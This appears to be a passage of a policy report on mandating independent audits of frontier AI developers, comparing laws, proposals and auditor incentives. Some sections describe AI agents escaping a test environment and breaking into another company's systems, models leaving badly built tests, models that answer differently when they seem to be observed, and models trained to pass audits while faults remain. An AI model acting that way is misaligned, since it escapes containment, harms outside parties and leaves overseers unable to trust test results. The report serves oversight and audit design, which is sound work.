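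An outside auditor in Illinois could therefore discover the shortened biological tests in the earlier example. But if the company's framework promises only to test for dangerous capabilities where appropriate, three days of testing may satisfy it. A developer that names its tests and the time it will spend on them takes a greater risk of failing an audit against its own framework, so these audits could reward vague wording.

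New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, in most cases within 72 hours, but does not require an outside audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing AI auditors, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over the model. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to have their models tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as by their own staff. Meta declined to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it.

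The code has two main exceptions. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also proceed without an evaluator if it searched early enough and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. The second exception avoids the kind of queue that built up for Europe's medical devices, but it lets a shortage of evaluators weaken the duty without any change to the text. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models, including with fines.

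### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft AI bill that included a national audit mandate. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would have required audits twice a year at developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats opposed the draft.

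The sponsors later split the draft, and on 23 July they introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill. Under the bill, the government would license competing verifiers and hold them to one standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. It could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate in practice. Fathom expects competition to improve the verifiers' methods. However, competition for customers made car inspectors in Chile more lenient, and the threat of losing a licence may do little to stop AI verifiers from doing the same. Catastrophes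 are rare, so a careless verifier could work for years before one exposed its mistakes.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

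### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to get into computer systems without permission.
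2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads both sets of reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

The third layer is the third-party audit, but the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. It also contains no penalty for breaking the promise. A company could therefore hire a sympathetic consultant for a week, keep the report private and still claim to have complied. The board committee is more useful, because directors who have read a warning will find it harder to claim later that they did not know.

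Two developers had already promised closer outside scrutiny. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

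| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training |
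| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to help find and correct faults |

Depending on the task, the evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Most auditors in other industries had much less access to the firms they checked. PIP's notified body never opened the company's purchase records, and AIB's auditor did not ask a peanut plant for its salmonella results.

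OpenAI chose the evaluators and decides what each one needs. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants also work inside the company, but the owner cannot choose or remove them. Goodfire's job is also closer to consulting, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work, although it will publish its findings. If Goodfire helped correct a model and later audited it, it would be judging its own work, which AB 1405 forbids in a covered audit. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase, with longer embedded engagements to follow.

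### Outside reviews and tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let outside reviewers examine what had happened. The incident increased political pressure for outside checks.

The nonprofit METR carried out one of the reviews. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That figure excludes staff costs, yet it is more than four times the rough cost of an entire outside audit under the EPA's chemical rules. METR also used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A reviewer presumably needs an AI model to read the agents' records in reasonable time, but a model might fail to flag behaviour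 that resembles its own, so people still need to check a sample of its conclusions.

The review shows that a developer can give outsiders enough access to investigate a complicated failure, at least when it wants to. An evaluator might not get the same access before an accident, when the findings could delay a profitable release. An evaluator who relies on free credits from the developer may also have to stop work if the developer stops providing them.

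In some other cases during 2026, tests by outside evaluators led models into real companies' systems. The evaluators were measuring how well a model could attack computers in a closed environment, but the environment was not properly closed. Boiler inspectors reduce a similar danger by testing with water instead of steam. Evaluators need an equivalent precaution, because a more capable model is more likely to find a way out of a badly built test.

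These tests suggest that auditors must be able to contain a model as well as know what to measure. An organisation might design excellent tests of a model's hacking ability yet lack the engineers to isolate the model from the internet. A regulator that licenses AI auditors would therefore have reason to inspect both their methods and their test environments. The failures are weak evidence against outside testing in general, because OpenAI's agents also escaped from a test at OpenAI itself.

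### What California's expert group recommended

On 18 November in Washington, Newsom presented the report he had ordered. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes an 85-page plan that he offered as a template for federal law. Former White House technology officials Jason Goldman and Alondra Nelson advised on it, as did the academics Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich.

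*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mainly proposes that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent checks of companies throughout the training, development and use of their models. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) adds that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. The last requirement would prevent developers from keeping a critical report inside the company, as they can under the White House Accord.

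CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several more recommendations that affect audits:

- The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise.
- The legislature should consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers would not hire their own.
- Companies would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
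- Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit that use.
- Protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.

At a state senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous said that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the labs would keep working with them. His testimony gave legislators a reason to consider assigning auditors to labs. The auditors in Gujarat faced similar pressure, although METR's staff also have a professional interest in exposing danger and were unusually open about the problem.

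The expert group left the final choice of who selects and pays the auditor to the legislature, as Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI notes in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). The group proposed a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. If companies can decide how much auditing to buy beyond the minimum, the surcharge gives them a small reason to buy less.

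The state could also order a company to shut down a model given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the company could challenge it in court. IVOs would check in advance that the shutdown mechanism worked. A related case is already before California's courts. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had developed and tested models without adequate safeguards.

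None of the recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them after he takes office in January.

### The eight design questions

The table leaves out SB 53 and the RAISE Act because neither requires an outside audit. The FRONTIER Act column describes the bill as introduced in July, before Trahan began to rewrite it.

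| Question | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act | White House Accord | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law; audits from 2028 | Applies to companies that sign | Bill | Voluntary promise | Proposal |
| Who requires the audit? | Nobody | The state | The code, as a way to comply with the AI Act | Congress | Nobody | The state |
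| Who selects the auditor? | The client | The developer, presumably | The developer | The developer, presumably, from licensed verifiers | The developer | Undecided; possibly the state |
| Who pays? | The client | The developer, presumably | The developer, presumably | The developer, presumably | Unspecified | Undecided |
| What standard applies? | California law | The act's safety duties, presumably | Control of systemic risks | Adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk | The company's own controls | State minimum standards |
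| What access does the auditor have? | Report must state the audit's limits | The act sets rules | Enough for the evaluation | No detail in Fathom's account | Unspecified | Sufficient access to models |
| Who sees the report? | The client | The act sets rules on publication | The European Commission | No detail in Fathom's account | A board committee | State regulators, without redactions |
| What follows a bad finding? | Report must list remedies | No detail in the Transparency Coalition's account | Developer must address the risk; Commission can fine it | Government can act against an imminent catastrophe | Board committee should ensure a repair | Corrective orders; shutdown in an emergency |
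| Who checks the auditor? | The state, through the register and credential | No detail in the Transparency Coalition's account | Nobody accredits evaluators | Government, which can revoke a licence | Nobody | The state, which can revoke a licence |

California's existing laws focus mainly on the last question, whereas Illinois began by requiring audits. The two states' rules could eventually complement each other if Illinois accepted auditors with California's credential, but SB 813 does not require it to.

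### Arguments about a mandate

Some developers now support compulsory audits, at least in principle. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had not supported a federal audit mandate before. His counterpart at Anthropic, Tino Cuéllar, was more general about the California report, saying the company was encouraged to see it advance the discussion of independent evaluation. Cuéllar had helped to write *Trust but Verify* before joining Anthropic, and another of its writers works for Transluce, one of OpenAI's evaluators. Few people know this field well, and many of them move between the developers, the evaluators and the bodies that advise on the rules.

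Large developers may have several reasons to support outside audits. An audit may reassure customers and help a careful company that fears a less careful competitor. A single federal rule would also be easier to follow than several state ones, especially if it replaced a stricter state law. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley in Congress, thinks agreement between developers and safety advocates on outside audits could help legislation move quickly.

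Becerra argues for a mandate because he thinks companies should not grade their own safety. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, wants the state to set minimum standards and independent organisations to verify them. AVERI also supports covering companies that spend heavily on AI research even if their revenue is too low to meet SB 53's threshold. The governor's office chose these comments to publicise the plan, so they are not a fair sample of opinion.

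Critics of regulation make a serious case that audit rules could come too early. AI changes quickly, and no existing test can establish that a model is safe in every situation. A law that fixed today's methods could make companies spend money on tests that soon provide little useful information, and a favourable report might reassure the public without good reason. *Trust but Verify* partly agrees, warning that premature rules can entrench ineffective policies but that delay can expose people to serious harm. Fathom proposes putting the safety goal in law and letting verifiers change their methods. This makes the law more durable but gives verifiers and developers more room to argue over what counts as adequate.

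Opponents can also argue that outside testing creates security risks. An evaluator with access to unreleased models and source code is another possible target for thieves, and some evaluators have already failed to contain the models they were testing. These risks are good reasons to limit access to qualified organisations and supervise their work, but weaker reasons to leave all testing to developers, who have also failed to contain models.

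Supporters of faster action worry that the slower timetable will put safeguards in place too late. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as summer 2027, and that controls need to be in place within nine months at most. That forecast is uncertain, and Wiblin is campaigning for the plan. If he is right, California would have barely finished writing its criteria for IVOs by that summer, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois would still be months away.

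## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI audits

California's expert group left open who should choose and pay AI auditors. The evidence from older industries is strongest on this question, because economists have compared several ways of hiring auditors. That evidence is less helpful for auditing AI models, which change every few months and may behave differently during a test.

### Pooled pay and the fear of losing access

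AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. Evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed the state's new auditor laws, that they must be careful because they want developers to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. She compares the current arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

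Auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when a central pool paid them, although the experiment also changed how auditors were assigned and how their work was checked. But the law already required every plant in that experiment to accept an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI developers mostly take part voluntarily, so evaluators need their goodwill to test the next model. Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers could therefore soften a report to keep its access.

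Pooled pay therefore needs to come with a right of access. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes agreements that combine several years of funding with access to models, including those a company uses only internally, so that the company cannot quietly withdraw the funding or the access. Money is a smaller obstacle than access. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. For a developer at California's revenue threshold of $500 million, a levy of 0.2 per cent of revenue would raise $1 million, enough for an audit at the low end of that estimate.

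Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body appoint auditors from a pool according to their expertise. This would stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, but the pool is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety assessments. Gujarat could draw from dozens of firms that could sample waste water, whereas a regulator looking for experts in AI deception might have only two or three candidates, and one of them might already work for a rival developer.

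### Losing one client out of six

About half a dozen American companies train the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues note that rules for financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's yearly fees. An auditor with six clients that pay equal fees gets 17 per cent from each. If three auditors each take two of the six developers, each client supplies half its auditor's fees. Auditors could reduce these shares by also working for banks or hospitals that use AI, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

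A lost client is also harder to replace in a small market. In the model applied to Gujarat, a false report pays when the expected loss from honesty exceeds the expected penalty for lying. Suppose an audit costs $1 million a year, an honest auditor has an even chance of losing the client, and someone detects one false report in five:

- An auditor in a large market finds a new client after a year. Honesty costs it $500,000 on average, so a penalty above $2.5 million deters a false report.
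- An AI auditor cannot replace the client for five years, because the other developers already have auditors. Honesty costs it $2.5 million on average, and the penalty must exceed $12.5 million.

The larger penalty is more than twice the yearly income of an auditor with six such clients. The auditor might go bankrupt before paying it, so raising the fine further would add little deterrence. Fixed costs make the problem worse. If specialists and secure computers cost $5.5 million a year, the auditor makes $500,000 with six clients and loses $500,000 with five.

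Central assignment of auditors is easier to run in a small market, because a public body would have only six developers to match with auditors and could look closely at every match.

### Insurers instead of clients

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that insurers check AI developers. The law would require each developer to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would either assess the developer or hire an evaluator to do so. If the insurer missed a danger, it would have to pay for the resulting harm. It would reassess the developer after a big change, such as a new training run, and charge higher premiums when the risk was unclear.

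Boiler insurers had the same motive to inspect carefully, up to the limit of their policies. That limit is the main difficulty for AI. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. An insurer that can lose only $1 billion has little more reason to study such an event than a paid auditor does. Weil accepts this and would add public oversight of extreme risks and make insurers liable for false risk assessments. He also expects precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment, to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

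Weil doubts that licensing can keep developer-paid auditors honest. He argues that a government with enough expertise to judge the auditors would hardly need them. This overstates the problem, because the government could check auditors by repeating a sample of their audits. That would still require some government experts, but fewer than performing every audit.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

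Audits of the same company can justify very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference explicit. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from a larger market for audits, but the definitions of the levels also describe what those audits would miss.

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not help with cyberattacks, that it tested the chatbot properly before release, and that it is not hiding a more dangerous model.

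At AAL-1, limited assurance, the auditor reads a few internal documents and tests one system through the same kind of API that outside programmers use, but can switch off some safety filters. This audit can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, glaring gaps between policies and documents, and basic failures of safeguards. It will miss abilities that only a skilled attacker could draw out, differences between the documents and actual practice, and anything the company hides. The auditor can therefore test the first claim but must largely accept the other two.

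At AAL-2, moderate assurance, the auditor interviews staff, reads records of decisions and past incidents, and repeats some of the company's own tests. It also checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. In the areas it examines, it can detect careless work, selective reporting of good results, and staff ignoring the written policy. It can now check the second claim, but it will miss a well-concealed training run and problems outside its sample.

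At AAL-3, high assurance, the auditor may examine any part of the company, including the inner workings of every model, and monitors the company continuously for several years. The company no longer pays the auditor directly. The auditor compares the computing power the company has with what its known projects used. If a tenth is unaccounted for, it may have gone to an undisclosed model. A similar check of PIP's purchases would have exposed its unapproved silicone. An AAL-3 audit could expose most concealment and any large secret training run, but not a sophisticated deception in which someone tampers with the monitoring.

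At AAL-4, very high assurance, several independently selected teams assume that the company is trying to deceive them. They inspect sites without warning, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. They could find even fairly small secret training runs, but could still miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography that protects the records. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as checking an AI agreement between the United States and China.

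| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible now |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

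Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can be misleading. The public chatbot may be well protected while a less restricted version runs inside the company, or while thieves could steal the model and run it without safeguards. Changing a model's settings after it has been tested can also make it more dangerous.

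Giving auditors deep access creates a risk of theft. Developers can reduce that risk by having auditors work on site or in secure computing environments, but one such system, tested with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, had been used only on small models outside normal service.

Working on site can also weaken independence. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warns that auditors who go to the company's Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. European device rules limit this familiarity by requiring a new lead auditor after three years.

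Disputes over publication are likely even when evaluators have good access. Under Dario Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary details from the evaluators' reports, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to make deletions defeats the purpose. A compromise is to have an outsider judge the deletions. The evaluator METR has done this once, reading the full version of an Anthropic safety document and saying publicly whether the deletions were reasonable.

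### When a public body should do the audit

Stein and colleagues divide an audit into three stages: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. They use a three-step logic to decide who should do each. A test of whether an unreleased model could help an amateur make a biological weapon shows how it works:

1. Assess how critical the work is. An attack could kill many outsiders, nobody can estimate its probability well, the test is expensive, and the answers would themselves be useful to an attacker. All four considerations favour a public body or an auditor that it appoints.
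2. Find out who has the staff, expertise and access, or could build them. Government scientists may know secret details about weapons, while a specialist nonprofit may be better at getting a model to reveal what it can do.
3. Match the auditors to the stages. The public body could design the test with the nonprofit's help, appoint the nonprofit to run it, and judge the results itself.

Stein and colleagues would give private firms a larger role in checking a developer's ordinary office security, under public supervision, because many firms already do this work.

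An evaluator that collects the evidence but leaves a public body to decide whether the model passes will find it harder to please a developer. This arrangement only works if the public body keeps enough expertise to judge the results. The FAA kept formal responsibility for the 737 MAX but delegated most of the work, and it did not fully understand the software it had approved. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. The UK's institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart has far fewer resources. Both compete for staff with companies that can pay much more.

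Developers also disagree about what should follow a bad result. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework could not block a release. Anthropic proposes tests modelled on the FAA's and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed them. The power to block a release is a stronger safeguard, but it gives developers more reason to pressure whoever judges the tests.

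### Standards that change with the technology

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed audit standards for AI can do more harm than good. It points out that a standard written for the original ChatGPT would have been inadequate by the end of 2023, after OpenAI had replaced the underlying model and added images. A fixed limit can also become a target. If the law allows a risk score of up to 50 and each improvement costs money, developers will aim for 49. Once a test is public, its questions can get into the data that developers use to train new models, and those models then pass because they were trained on the test.

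Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent audit standards board that would keep revising the tests, with developers, regulators and the public taking part. Auditors would also examine how a developer builds its models and treats employees who raise concerns. They would report dangers even if the developer had since corrected them, because relying on auditors to catch mistakes is itself a weakness, which remains after the mistakes are fixed. Any confidentiality agreement between auditor and developer would be public, so readers would know what the auditor could not disclose.

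The American boiler code is a good precedent, since volunteer engineers wrote it and states made it binding. But boilers changed slowly enough for a committee to keep up. An AI board would have to revise its tests much more often, and each revision would give developers another chance to lobby for easier ones. Offshore drilling shows the risk, because the industry's own association wrote the safety standard and the association's safety center accredited the auditors. Nguyen and colleagues would spend industry money on shared testing equipment and none of it on writing standards.

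Brundage and colleagues, like Fathom, would limit auditor shopping under flexible standards by fixing the goals and letting only the methods change. For example, the law could require that a model not give significant help to someone making a nerve agent, while the board decided each year how to test this. Scores from different years would not be comparable, but they would all measure progress toward the same goal.

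A board alone would not stop audits from turning into box-ticking. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements prevent tests from becoming a performance. The Jensen Farms audit gives O'Shaughnessy's view some support, since the auditor deducted points only for breaches of regulations. But voluntary audits are hardly a solution, because a careless company can decline them. It would be better to make tests compulsory and also give auditors time to investigate whatever worries them, without telling the company in advance.

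### Peer review among competitors

Simpson and colleagues think voluntary industry bodies can contribute to AI safety because developers have much of the expertise. They draw lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and address five of their recommendations to industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", as a complement to a company's own. It publishes guidance but does not inspect its members, whereas INPO sends inspectors to nuclear plants.

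INPO could rely on pressure from insurers and the NRC, but AI developers face less pressure of this kind. They also compete directly, so an engineer on loan from a rival could learn how a developer trains its models, which is far more valuable than knowing how a neighbouring utility maintains its pumps.

Peer review would be easier where sharing helps everybody and reveals few trade secrets. For example, developers could inspect one another's test environments to see whether a model could escape. An escape damages the whole industry's reputation, and competitors would learn little about building better models from the design of a secure test environment.

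A stronger industry body would need legal backing. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that developers should write binding safety rules under government oversight, as parts of the financial industry do. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, which brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body under the SEC (cited in Fortune, 2026).

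The FINRA model gives public representatives more board seats than the industry. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because the public members' interests can change over time until the board no longer puts the public first. Unlike FINRA's examiners, the AI body would produce findings that foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

### The board that inspects accountants

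Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. Public companies and brokers pay fees to fund the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its budget and rules.

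The board inspects audit firms with more than 100 public clients every year and others at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's completed audits, read the working papers and question the auditors. They record a serious deficiency when the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, even if the company's accounts were correct. The board reports that inspectors found such deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

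There is some evidence that the inspections improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported weaknesses in its financial controls. This comparison is useful because inspectors' access depended mainly on the country, not the auditor, though countries that refused inspectors may have differed in other ways.

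The board has also had trouble keeping its inspection plans secret. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors would review, so it could improve those files beforehand. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges that included this leak. Inspectors at an AI oversight board would face the same temptation in a smaller profession, where they could expect their next job offer to come from the people they inspect.

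In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. Supporters thought the SEC could do the job without a separate, expensive organisation, while critics feared that experienced inspectors would leave. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill, and Congress dropped it. That July the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman. Industry fees had protected the board from yearly fights over public spending, but they did not protect it from a change of government.

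For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the board's members, which would make it harder for any one government to capture the board. They also suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access as the first. The PCAOB can compare hundreds of firms, but an AI board might have only a few auditors and six clients to study. It would struggle to tell a lenient auditor from one with unusually safe clients, so repeating whole audits would matter more for AI than for accounting.

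### No agreed standard, constant change and few disasters

Without an agreed definition of a safe model, auditors are limited in what they can certify. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of frontier assessment, and want any standards body to call its early results provisional. Still, inspectors were pressure-testing steamboat boilers more than 60 years before ASME published its first code. An AI auditor can likewise check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, even without knowing whether those tests prove the model safe. The greater obstacle is that developers' promises are often too vague to check, as Brundage and colleagues found. The standard used at Brumadinho similarly left the minimum safety factor to the engineers' judgement, and they signed the dam's stability declaration.

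The speed at which AI systems change is a more serious difference. If a developer makes an important change every two months, an auditor who comes once a year examines only one of six versions. Aviation faced a milder form of this problem when Boeing made MCAS more powerful after its early test flights. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that state the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to end a certificate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated AI research, and to report important changes within four business days. A regulator could use these reports to decide when to send auditors back, though it would have to trust developers to report honestly between visits.

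Disasters are rare, so it is hard to measure whether audits work. Suppose each of six developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none of them causes one over five years is about 21 per cent, so a clean record would be weak evidence that their auditors are effective. The NRC faces the same difficulty with nuclear power, and it studies events that could have led to an accident. AI had several such events in 2026, including the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test. Regulators can learn a lot from these events if developers report them fully, and auditors can check whether a company has corrected the causes.

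### Models that may behave differently in tests

Factories have hidden evidence from auditors, as PIP did with its silicone. In an AI audit, the model itself may detect signs of a test and change its answers, which a boiler cannot do. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, one of OpenAI's evaluators, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Some older models wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer models no longer do this, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

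The Volkswagen emissions case is a partial precedent for AI audits. In 2015 the company admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Chiodo recommends a similar remedy for AI, observing models when they show no sign of detecting that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use do not help to anticipate new problems. A dangerous ability might also appear only when a user asks for it, so an auditor who relies on ordinary use may see it too late.

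Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software, so investigators could look for the code and question the people responsible. An AI model, however, could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it. An honest developer could then tell auditors everything it knows and still mislead them. Manheim and colleagues also worry that repeatedly testing and correcting a model could teach it to pass audits while the underlying fault remained.

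Auditors can look for signs of this inside the model or compare its behaviour in several disguised settings, but Steinhardt says the field does not really know how to solve the problem. This difference weakens the lessons of older industries more than the other three do, because even with deeper access and better pay, auditors would still be unsure what a good test result means. Until that changes, they should rely more on safeguards that work even if the model misbehaves, such as limits on which computers the model can reach.

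### Protections against erosion and their costs

An AI audit mandate could start well and still weaken in the ways older mandates did. Each protection below addresses one of those ways, and each has a drawback.

| Protection | Erosion it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy and public assignment of auditors | Auditor shopping | Auditors spend time learning about new companies |
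| Certificates that lapse after an important change | Narrowing scope, as old audits cover less of the current system | More audits, and possibly a queue |
| A second team repeats a random sample of audits | Routinisation | About 20 per cent more spending if it repeats one audit in five |
| Government experts perform some audits themselves | Growing delegation | Salaries for scarce specialists |
| Regular replacement of tests | Routinisation | Results are harder to compare between years |
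| Published evidence before any cut in an audit's scope | Narrowing scope and repeal | Slower removal of useless checks |

Government expertise is the most expensive item. If 200 specialists cost $300,000 each, they would cost $60 million a year, ten times the cost of a $1 million audit at each of six developers. This expense is easier to justify if the same people also investigate incidents and develop new tests. A smaller group could repeat some private audits but might not be able to take over if a private auditor failed.

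Expiring certificates could cause a queue like the one for European medical devices. A regulator would then have to hold back models that might be safe or extend certificates that might be out of date. The regulator could shorten the queue by requiring a new audit only of the parts a change affects. But developers would have a reason to describe changes narrowly, as Boeing did with MCAS, so auditors would need to check some of those descriptions.

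Requiring regulators to publish evidence before they cut an inspection would make it harder to weaken a mandate quietly. With only six AI developers, a randomised trial of a proposed cut would be too small to show much, so the regulator would have to rely on records of what the inspection had found and whether anyone else would have found it. Waiting for this evidence would sometimes keep a useless check in place for an extra year or two.

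A legislature or an agency can still repeal the mandate by the proper procedure, as the EPA did with its chemical audits.
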